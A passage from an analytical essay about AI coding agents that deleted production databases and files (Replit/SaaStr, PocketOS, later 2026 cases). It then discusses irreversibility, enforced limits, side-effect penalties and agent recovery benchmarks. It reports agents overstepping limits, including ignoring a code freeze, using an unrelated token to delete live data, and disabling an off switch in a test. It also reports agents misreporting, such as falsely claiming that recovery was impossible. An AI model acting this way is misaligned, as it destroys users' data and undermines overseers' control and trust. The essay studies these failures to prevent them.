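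Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems. When he returned to the project, he found that the agent had erased the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. SaaStr's own account puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had run destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin had warned it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

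The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Replit apps also used one database for both test and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent meant only to develop the app could therefore delete the live records.

Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to messages quoted by SFist (2025). That instruction called for in-the-loop control, but nothing made the agent wait for his consent. In practice he was on the loop, and he was away from the project. He could have prevented the deletion only by refusing before the agent ran its commands, and the agent never asked him.

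The agent then told him that recovery was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe this, even though Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The data was recovered, but SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented this. Like the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, Lemkin relied on a report he could have checked elsewhere. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it could not look up whether its claim was true.

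Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within 72 hours he announced several changes. The most important was an enforced limit: Replit would give each app separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. It would also make data easier to restore, let the agent consult the documentation, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

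SaaStr thinks separate databases would have prevented the loss entirely, but doubts that the planning mode is a true code freeze. Both judgements seem right. An agent confined to a test database can still ignore a freeze and change code, but it can't destroy the live records.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, gives the following sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

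1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token.
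5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data, and the backups stored with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental desks that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

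Crane's post does not describe anyone watching the agent's steps, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Even a person reading every line would have had little chance of stopping the deletion. If the nine seconds include the search for the token, that person would have had less than a third of the 30 seconds that the supervisor in the pump example needed when she looked at exactly the right moment. Once the request reached Railway, PocketOS had no time to intervene, because the API deleted data immediately.

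To prevent the deletion, a person or a machine would have had to refuse the request before it was carried out. Cursor could have asked for approval before sending it. Railway's server could have rejected the use of a domain token to delete a volume, or delayed the deletion. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, giving customers 48 hours to undo them. The same delay, instead of nine seconds, would have given even a supervisor who checks her email once a day time to intervene.

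### Three accounts of the cause

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, including how Railway stored backups. Cursor advertised "destructive guardrails", and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a tool gives its model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the services that agents call to enforce limits, using tokens with narrower permissions and confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone. He also wants backups stored elsewhere.

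In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the API treated the request like any other from an authorised script. He admits that the deletion went through an old route without the 48-hour delay. He also says that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but he does not specify which copy the recovered data came from.

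Crane claims that every Railway token has total authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including some that work only for one project or one environment. He says PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

As Abdelwahab says, a token restricted to staging would have blocked the request. But PocketOS wanted a token to manage its domains, and a staging token would not have worked if these included the live site's domains. Only one of the options Abdelwahab lists, a login system meant for outside apps, has permissions for particular kinds of action. Crane therefore overstates his case, but he is right that a customer could limit where a token worked more easily than what it could do there.

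Other critics blame PocketOS. Readers of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes or work near live data. A reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, says that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes a defense of PocketOS that compares it to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist.

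The first of these criticisms is mistaken, because Crane had not knowingly given the agent this power. The point about the stray key is stronger. The staging environment was supposed to be separate from production, but this separation, like the oversight, was only nominal, because an agent working in staging could read a file containing a token that worked on both.

Railway eventually responded by delaying every deletion by 48 hours, including those requested through the API. This is better than asking for a typed confirmation, since an agent can also type "DELETE". Sending a code to someone's phone would stop the agent, but it would also interrupt every legitimate script that removes old volumes at night. A delay lets those scripts run and gives a person time to stop a mistaken deletion.

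Tests of the agent's behaviour would have been a weaker safeguard. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not be possible and that "we have evals for this" (evals are tests of how an AI system behaves). Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but they could not restrain another company's agent that had found a valid token.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

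Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Parts of the reply are useful because they can be compared with other evidence. Crane confirms that the rules mentioned in the reply resemble those in Cursor's published material and his own project. This supports the claim that the agent had relevant instructions and that they did not stop it. The claim about guessing is much harder to check.

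A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. After an accident, the conversation contains the rules, the commands, the damage and an accusation, so a plausible continuation is an apology that lists the commands and the rules they broke. The model has no record of the calculations that produced the earlier command. Unless it wrote down its reasons at the time, it has to reconstruct them, much as an outsider would.

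A confession helps to identify a cause only if the agent would probably have written something different had the cause been different. Suppose, hypothetically, that two explanations of the PocketOS deletion are equally likely at first. In one, the agent wrongly took the volume to belong to staging. In the other, nothing in its processing represented the question of which environment the volume belonged to. If it would later write "I guessed" 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, the probability of the first explanation after reading the confession is

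0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent.

The confession has then moved the estimate by about one percentage point, however sincere it sounds.

The questions people ask an agent also influence its answers. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission" during the freeze, and the agent agreed, listed its offences and wrote that it had "panicked". SaaStr repeated that word, in quotation marks, in its explanation of the incident. No independent evidence suggests anything like panic, and the same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that his data were gone for good.

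Retelling can make such statements look better supported than they are. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but Railway's servers would have received only the agent's request, not its reasons. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, instead warns readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot supplied some of them.

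An agent's statements about the commands it ran are more useful than its statements about its motives. In early 2026 Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted years of family photos. According to Futurism, the agent explained that its script had run a deletion command on a folder it wrongly assumed was separate and empty. An investigator could check that explanation against the script and the folders. The best evidence of an agent's reasons is what it wrote before the deletion, because no accusation had yet influenced the text, though even this may omit what led to the command.

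### Later incidents and stronger models

Crane stressed that PocketOS had been using the best model it could buy. Accounts from later in 2026 suggest that better models did not end such deletions, and so that weak models were not the main cause. But the accounts vary in quality, and one widely repeated story turned out to have nothing to do with AI.

| Month in 2026 | What disappeared | Reported mistake | Basis of the account |
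|---|---|---|---|
| July | All 22 tables of a live database | Agent named the live database as a disposable one | News report of the developer's Reddit post |
| September | 48,218 files | Agent followed links out of a test copy | News reports of a Reddit post, since deleted |
| October | The edit of a television series | Human error and a failed backup | The broadcaster's investigation, as reported in the press |
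| November | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Not established | Press reports of the owner's public warning |

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes the July case. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix the database's structure without asking him.

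The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to databases. One of Prisma's commands compares two versions of a database's structure by emptying a "shadow" database and rebuilding it from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated record, so two tables missing from that record were not recreated.

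A rule against deleting data might not have prevented the loss, because the command was meant to make a comparison and the agent would have had to recognise that this involved a deletion. A separate test database, or an account that could only read the live one, would have prevented the loss either way. On the day of Antipov's report, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the next version of Prisma would have no reset command and no shadow database. Madden's claim that agents "keep wiping" databases comes from a company promoting a remedy and does not establish how common the problem is.

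The agent behaved better than Replit's in that it soon stopped, wrote that it needed to check for damage, and told the developer it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab had written that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, but this one did not. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources, and the agent's quick report may have helped, but it came too late to save the tables.

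In the September case, a developer told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of his files and not to touch the original, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds. The copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated them as real folders and followed them into the original.

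If this is accurate, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. A supervisor who took five seconds to notice and five more to stop it would still have lost nearly 4,700 files. The deletion also ruined the project's version history, which was stored on the same computer. But the original post is gone, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the story, so it is better evidence of how such an error can happen than of this particular loss.

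The October story about a Swedish reality show does not work as an example of an AI agent deleting data. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, repeated a claim by unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, where it deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but no named witness contradicts its finding. The raw footage survived, and editors must cut the series again.

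In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered them through Dropbox, which kept earlier versions outside the agent's reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's reply, which began by agreeing that Baude was right to be angry and said it had acted "through my own carelessness", an explanation that reveals very little about the cause. Baude has not disclosed which model he used, so it is impossible to tell from this case whether stronger models make fewer such mistakes.

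The July case shows that a stronger model can still make this kind of mistake. None of these accounts includes the number of similar tasks that ended safely, so they cannot show whether the rate of such mistakes has risen or fallen. They suggest that better obedience would solve only part of the problem. Although the Replit agent disobeyed a clear order, the agents in July and September may have been trying to do what their users wanted but mistaken about which data they were changing.

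A command can delete the wrong files even when the agent has chosen the right target. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that the agent tried to delete a small temporary folder. The command passed through two programs that interpret commands differently, and the folder's name was probably lost between them. Windows apparently deleted the contents of the whole workspace instead. A limit on what the agent could delete would have prevented this, but no instruction to the agent would have.

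### Where enforced limits fall short

An enforced limit protects only the routes it covers. The hook recommended on Cursor's forum blocks commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. It would have missed both the request to Railway and the Prisma comparison in July, because neither contained a listed command. Permissions on the database itself are safer because they apply however the agent words its command. Until April, Railway's 48-hour delay had the same weakness as the hook, because it covered the website but not the old API route.

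The software that enforces a limit can also be faulty. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a bug in the mode meant to stop the agent from acting. Crane was collecting evidence against Cursor at the time, but such a bug is quite possible, and an untested limit deserves only modest trust.

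A badly placed limit may even keep an agent from stopping its own mistake. The CyberSec Guru, a small website, describes a Claude Code agent whose deletion script ran in the background for four minutes. The agent reportedly noticed and tried to shut the script down, but its own safety restrictions got in the way. The report is thin, but the problem is easy to avoid in principle, because restrictions on starting a deletion need not apply to stopping one.

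Limits also prevent useful work. The developer in July wanted the agent to repair the structure of his database, which it could not have done with read-only access. He could have let it work on a copy and then applied the changes himself, but that would have taken some time and required him to understand them. Instructions remain useful for the many preferences that cannot be set as permissions, such as which of two old tables is still worth keeping, but they are a poor choice when one misunderstanding could destroy the only copy of something.

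Even a partial limit can alert the supervisor to a problem. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex began deleting the rest of his drive, and he noticed only when Windows denied it access to certain files and error messages appeared. By then he had lost about 700 gigabytes.

Railway now warns customers of a pending deletion by emailing them a link to cancel it during the delay. One customer complained on the company's forum that deleted volumes were not disappearing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon later acknowledged that the deletions had worked and the volumes were still within the 48-hour delay. The customer had mistaken the delay for a fault and kept repeating the command.

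## What makes an action irreversible

Whether an action is irreversible depends on more than the action itself. After Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API, customers had two days to cancel the same command that had wiped PocketOS's volume.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means and time available. Applying the term therefore requires choosing an effect, the people whose means count, and a deadline. Whether the PocketOS deletion was irreversible depends on these choices. PocketOS could not restore its current bookings from its own backups. Railway could restore them, but not before customers arrived at the rental desks on Saturday morning.

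An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, whatever they cost. A company can replace a wrecked lorry, but a deleted photograph may be lost permanently even if it was worth almost nothing. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, blurs this distinction by classing an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". That is reasonable if nobody could pay the cost, because compensation is then unavailable. If the cost is merely painful, somebody can still choose to pay it, and calling the action irreversible obscures that choice.

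An action can be slow to repair or surprising without being irreversible. A slow repair still undoes the damage, unless someone needed what was lost in the meantime. To a developer's surprise, Prisma emptied his database in July 2026, but he recovered most of the data. An irreversible action can also be fully expected, as when a crew demolishes a building.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) formally defines an irreversible outcome more narrowly, as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. This definition helps a planner avoid getting stuck, but it leaves out harm to others. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian can still reach its destination, so the death would not count as irreversible unless the designers had made the pedestrian's survival part of the goal.

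### Deaths, deleted data and late repairs

Nobody can undo a death, whatever they prepared beforehand. People can undo a deletion, but only if a copy exists somewhere. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exactly restoring what an AI agent has changed:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
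3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second requirement because it needed Railway to recover the database, and the third because its customers had already turned up for their cars. The database came back on Monday, too late to help a driver who had needed a car on Saturday.

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish restoration from compensation, which produces a result that the affected person accepts as equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost. People differ in what they accept. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of plans for repairing damage done by an agent. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, but when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and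 1 is perfect agreement).

An undo command may not restore everything that was lost. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts, then used each browser's command for reopening a closed tab. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of them restored text from a richer editor. These were small tests with artificial drafts, but they show that whether an action is reversible can depend on the program.

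Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. In another of their tests, someone edited a file after the agent had made a mistake in it. Restoring the whole saved file removed the mistake but erased the later edit in all eight cases. PocketOS faced the same risk, because its customers had spent the weekend working from a three-month-old backup. Replacing that database with the one Railway recovered would have erased any bookings they had added.

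The best evidence on preparation comes from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). The researchers gave six small AI models tasks in nine database systems, then tried to recover whatever the models had destroyed, using only what each system keeps by default. Apache Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and none of its 432 trials ended with a permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15 per cent of trials on MySQL and SQLite.

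The real gap is probably smaller. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the only thing lost was a spare copy of one table, and the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have allowed recovery on a real server. Counting only original data, losses ranged from none on Cassandra to 11 per cent on Valkey. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. But when the researchers ran scripted mistakes on four systems with the minimum backups their makers recommend, they recovered all the protected data.

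### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which anyone can prevent the harm. It can come before, during or after the machine's action.

| Case | The machine's act | Point of no return | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The first missile leaves the launcher | At launch or within about 20 seconds | At the act or just after |
| Patriot, 2003 | The interceptors launch | The last moment to abort them in flight | After the act |
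| Uber, 2018 | The software holds back braking, 1.2 seconds before impact | 1.3 seconds before impact, with full braking by a person | Before the act |
| PocketOS, 2026 | The agent sends the deletion request | For the outage, when Railway's server received it; for permanent loss, never reached | At the act, or never |

The 20-second figure for the Vincennes comes from the airliner's speed and the distance it flew between launch and impact, about two miles. Even if the crew could have stopped the missiles in flight, nothing suggests that Rogers would have received better information in that time.

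Patriot's operators could abort an interceptor after launch, so the launch did not make the deaths inevitable. But to save White, the tactical director would have had to realise within seconds that the launchers had fired and that the target was friendly.

In the Uber crash, braking could no longer prevent the collision by the time the software recognised an emergency. A supervisor who waited for the software's decision and then corrected it instantly would still have been too late. But the collision and the death became unavoidable at different times, because braking hard even then might have made the impact survivable.

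Actions taken by software are often irreversible as soon as they happen. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected errors that AI agents had made during simulated tasks and tried to find the moment after which nobody could correct each one. Wherever they could establish that moment, it was when the agent took the erroneous action.

Software designers can delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's changes to a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until a separate commit step, so the agent finishes acting before anything irreversible happens. Railway's delay does the same for deletions. Neither method can delay a collision when a car is about to hit someone.

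### Were the recovered databases lost irreversibly?

The Replit and PocketOS databases were both recovered from copies that the agents could not reach. So was the database of DataTalks.Club, which an AI agent deleted in February 2026 along with its automatic snapshots. According to Kaya and colleagues, Amazon's support staff restored it a day later from a snapshot the company held internally.

The data loss from the deletions was therefore reversible, although the disruption was not. Whether a deletion can be reversed does not depend on what people knew at the time, even if recovery looked hopeless to them.

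But what people knew still matters, partly because a decision to take a risk has to rest on what is known beforehand. A backup that nobody knows about may limit the damage, but it can't justify giving an agent access to the only known copy. PocketOS was lucky in much the same way as a driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody.

Recovery also depends on someone attempting it. Lemkin nearly lost his data because he believed the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. If he had not tried one before the stored versions expired, the deletion would have become permanent. Agents can also leave people unaware that anything needs recovering. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20 per cent of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

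Often nobody can tell whether an error can be fixed. Dokme and colleagues examined 129 agent errors with full access to the simulated environments. They demonstrated a fix for 57 and proved that 15 were impossible to fix, but could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. A company deciding whether an agent may run a command usually knows much less than they did.

### The value of keeping an option open

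Economists have a precise argument for caution about irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it would be if left alone. If better information will arrive later, preserving the area now has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because the owner can still develop it after learning more but cannot undo development. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

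The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose a company pays $100 a month to store some old files and is planning for the next two months. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will need them, in which case losing them would cost $1,500. An audit at the end of the first month will determine whether it needs them.

| Choice | Files not needed (90%) | Files needed (10%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
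| Delete now | Saves $200 | Loses $1,300 | Gains $50 |
| Keep for both months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Keep for one month, then follow the audit | Saves $100 | $0 | Gains $90 |

Waiting for the audit is worth $40 more than deleting the files now, but a manager who compares only the first two rows will delete them. Without the audit, keeping the files for a month would be worth nothing extra, because deleting them a month later would save $100 but lose $150 on average. The whole $90 is therefore quasi-option value. This result doesn't depend on the manager disliking risk, because the table compares only averages.

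The result depends on the deletion being irreversible. If the company could restore deleted files for $50, deleting them now would be worth $185 on average and it would have no reason to wait. When the probability is below about 7 per cent, deleting immediately is best even without a backup. Between 7 and 13 per cent, the manager's two-row comparison gives the wrong answer.

The argument also requires that the information arrive whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original analysis assumed this. If the company could learn whether it needed the files only by deleting them and seeing who complained, it would learn nothing by waiting.

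### When waiting is irreversible too

Acting and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that both the costs of an investment or policy and the benefits it would protect may be irreversible. A defender facing an incoming missile has only a short time to fire, and waiting too long is as final as shooting down the wrong aircraft.

A calculation shows how much delay a check is worth. Suppose that a real missile would kill 1,000 people, a mistaken shot would kill two, and 7 per cent of missile symbols are real, which is roughly the share implied by the reports of false tracks in 2003. Firing at every symbol immediately would kill 0.93 × 2 = 1.86 people by mistake per symbol, on average. A perfect check would prevent those deaths. But if the delay lowers the chance of a successful interception by q, it adds 0.07 × 1,000 × q = 70q deaths. The check saves lives only if

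q < 1.86 ÷ 70 = 2.7 per cent.

So even with 93 per cent of the symbols false, the crew should check only if checking barely reduces their chance to intercept. This may well have been true for the battery that spared White's wingman, which was far from the supposed missile, but the battery that killed White believed a missile was about to land on its own position.

Uber's action suppression shows even more clearly why waiting should not be the default, since doing nothing preserves options only when the situation does not change in the meantime. Pausing to confirm that the hazard was real resembles what Arrow and Fisher argued for, but the car kept moving towards Herzberg during the pause.

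### Relative reachability, a measure of lost options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tried to give AI agents a general reason to avoid destroying options, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything the agents must not break. For each action, their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how many situations the agent can no longer bring about.

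The measure starts with R(x; y), which describes how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. It can also give lower scores to states that take longer to reach. The penalty compares the current state, c, with a baseline state, b, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing:

penalty = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0),

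where N is the number of possible states and the sum runs over every state s. A state adds to the penalty only if the agent's action has made it harder to reach.

In one test world, a small grid, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it into a corner gives the shortest route but leaves it stuck there permanently. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer and lets the agent push it back later, although the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. An older measure checks only whether the agent can return to the exact starting state. It can't after either push, so both get the maximum penalty of 1. Relative reachability instead penalizes the share of states the agent can no longer reach. In a simplified example with ten states, if the agent can still reach nine after the sideways push but only four after the corner push, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. This difference gives the agent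 a reason to take the longer route, which it did in the tests.

The designers also choose how heavily to weigh the penalty against the task. With a suitable weight, an agent will walk round a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette. This is sensible, because people want some irreversible things done.

Choosing the baseline was hard. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. Rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one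 step, and simulating what would happen afterwards, avoided both problems.

Even this baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Uber's software relied on a similar mistaken assumption, that holding back the brakes was the cautious choice.

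In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its task early. When the penalty was measured against a baseline in which the agent never acted, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, presumably because staying on gave them more options and so incurred no penalty. Agents penalised for gaining options as well left the switch alone, but penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

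The measure has never been practical for a system like PocketOS's. In its exact form, it compares every pair of possible states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. It also gives every state equal weight, so losing a year of bookings could count no more than losing some temporary files. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states matter more, but this brings back part of the work the measure was meant to avoid.

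### Whether AI agents recognise an irreversible step

Researchers in 2026 mostly tested language models directly instead of giving them a formal penalty. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used puzzles in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time to change one event. Anything the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs. The best strategy avoids these records, but the models read them in 4 per cent (DeepSeek Flash) to 72 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read them in 56 per cent of episodes, and its success rate was 67 per cent, compared with 94 per cent when reading had no consequences.

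Sonnet and two other models generally understood afterwards what they had lost. Adding a one-sentence reminder to every record, without marking the dangerous ones, cut their rates to between 1 and 6 per cent. The models could therefore work out the consequence, but often did not before acting. Time travel is a strange test, and the results may have little bearing on deletions, where the danger is easier to recognise.

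*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary office tasks. For example, an agent might be asked to book a hot tub for a woman whose client record, on another page, says she is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek and Qwen confirmed harmful bookings in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1 and 22 per cent. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol confirmed them in at most 3.6 per cent of runs, though some of these models also left much of the harmless work undone. The benchmark treats the confirmation as irreversible, but someone could often cancel a real booking before the appointment.

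Newer models also do better when researchers recreate real accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through ten destructive incidents. In the Replit case, both asked for permission during the code freeze. Across nine incidents, neither model caused harm in 27 sessions. In the tenth, a deletion first reported with Claude Cowork, both repeated the mistake every time. The result for the other nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that caused harm in 10 per cent of such sessions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through 27 without any.

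Making an action reversible can encourage agents to take it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a reservation when a search reported two matches but displayed only one. They then gave 13 older models a tool for restoring anything they had changed, and models that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 models that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the cases where they acted, so the user might not know there was anything to undo. The newest Claude and GPT models did better on the original task. They always opened the second record and then never acted, but the researchers did not test them with the restore tool.

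A separate program can judge whether an action is reversible, instead of the model. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks an action unless hand-written rules supply a good enough way to reverse it. This raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and stronger models often did worse. The score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the system may have stopped some serious errors that the score doesn't reflect.

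Such rules are hard to write. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, and marked 115 of them irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, he agreed with the draft for only 75 and usually chose a more cautious label for the rest. Part of the disagreement was over whether a notification sent to someone else counts as an irreversible effect.

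### Whether AI agents can undo their errors

Agents are much worse at repairing errors than at completing tasks. In *SecondChance*, 12 models took over immediately after an agent's error. The best completed 16 per cent of recoveries without help and 27 per cent with a repair plan. These figures include errors that nobody could have fixed. For 18 customer-service errors with a demonstrated fix, a complete recovery required correcting the error, finishing the job and telling the user about the mistake. GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 of these recoveries when it had a plan, while Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors but never completed a recovery.

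Damage can go unnoticed when a task succeeds. In 40 of 84 successful runs on one set of tasks, the original error, such as a duplicate payment, remained at the end. A supervisor who checked only whether the task was done would have missed these errors.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower problem, in which a server carries out a request but its confirmation never reaches the agent. An agent that tries again may charge a customer twice. Two small Llama models completed 84 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong, but when the confirmation went missing they recovered in only 47 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise do. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21 to 22 per cent when they used simple retries. If the fault came before the server had changed anything, their combined recovery rate was 78 per cent, because trying again was then harmless.

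The most effective remedy was to have every server in the test recognise and ignore repeated requests, which raised the two models' recovery rate to 97 per cent with no duplicate actions. Few designers of AI agents have included a comparable safeguard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none measured how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

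## Reviewing machine decisions at volume

Agents are bad at repairing their errors, so much of the protection has to come from a person who can refuse an action before the agent takes it. With coding agents, that person usually answers approval requests, allowing or refusing one proposed action at a time. Doctors who check a diagnosis suggested by software and officers who check a proposed target do similar work.

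Uber's operator watched a continuous process, and nothing signalled when she needed to pay attention. A reviewer instead gets a series of separate cases and must decide each one. The main difficulty is giving the hundredth case as much thought as the first when the machine has already suggested an answer.

### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist might report a tumour only because software marked a harmless shadow, or overlook a real tumour because the software did not mark it.

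Complacency can cause errors of omission, but a person can also look at all the evidence and still wrongly side with the machine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both problems to how people divide their attention.

Agreeing with a machine is not a bias in itself. Suppose that a machine is right in 99 per cent of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in two situations:

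- the machine is right and the reviewer wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9 per cent of cases
- the reviewer is right and the machine wrong: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9 per cent of cases

The machine is therefore right in eleven out of twelve disagreements, so a reviewer who knows only these figures should defer to it, even though she will sometimes follow wrong advice. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to give people evidence that deserves more weight than the machine's advice and test whether they use it.

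*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. The students had to watch instruments and respond to certain readings while doing other flying tasks. Half also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. The instruments were always correct, and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

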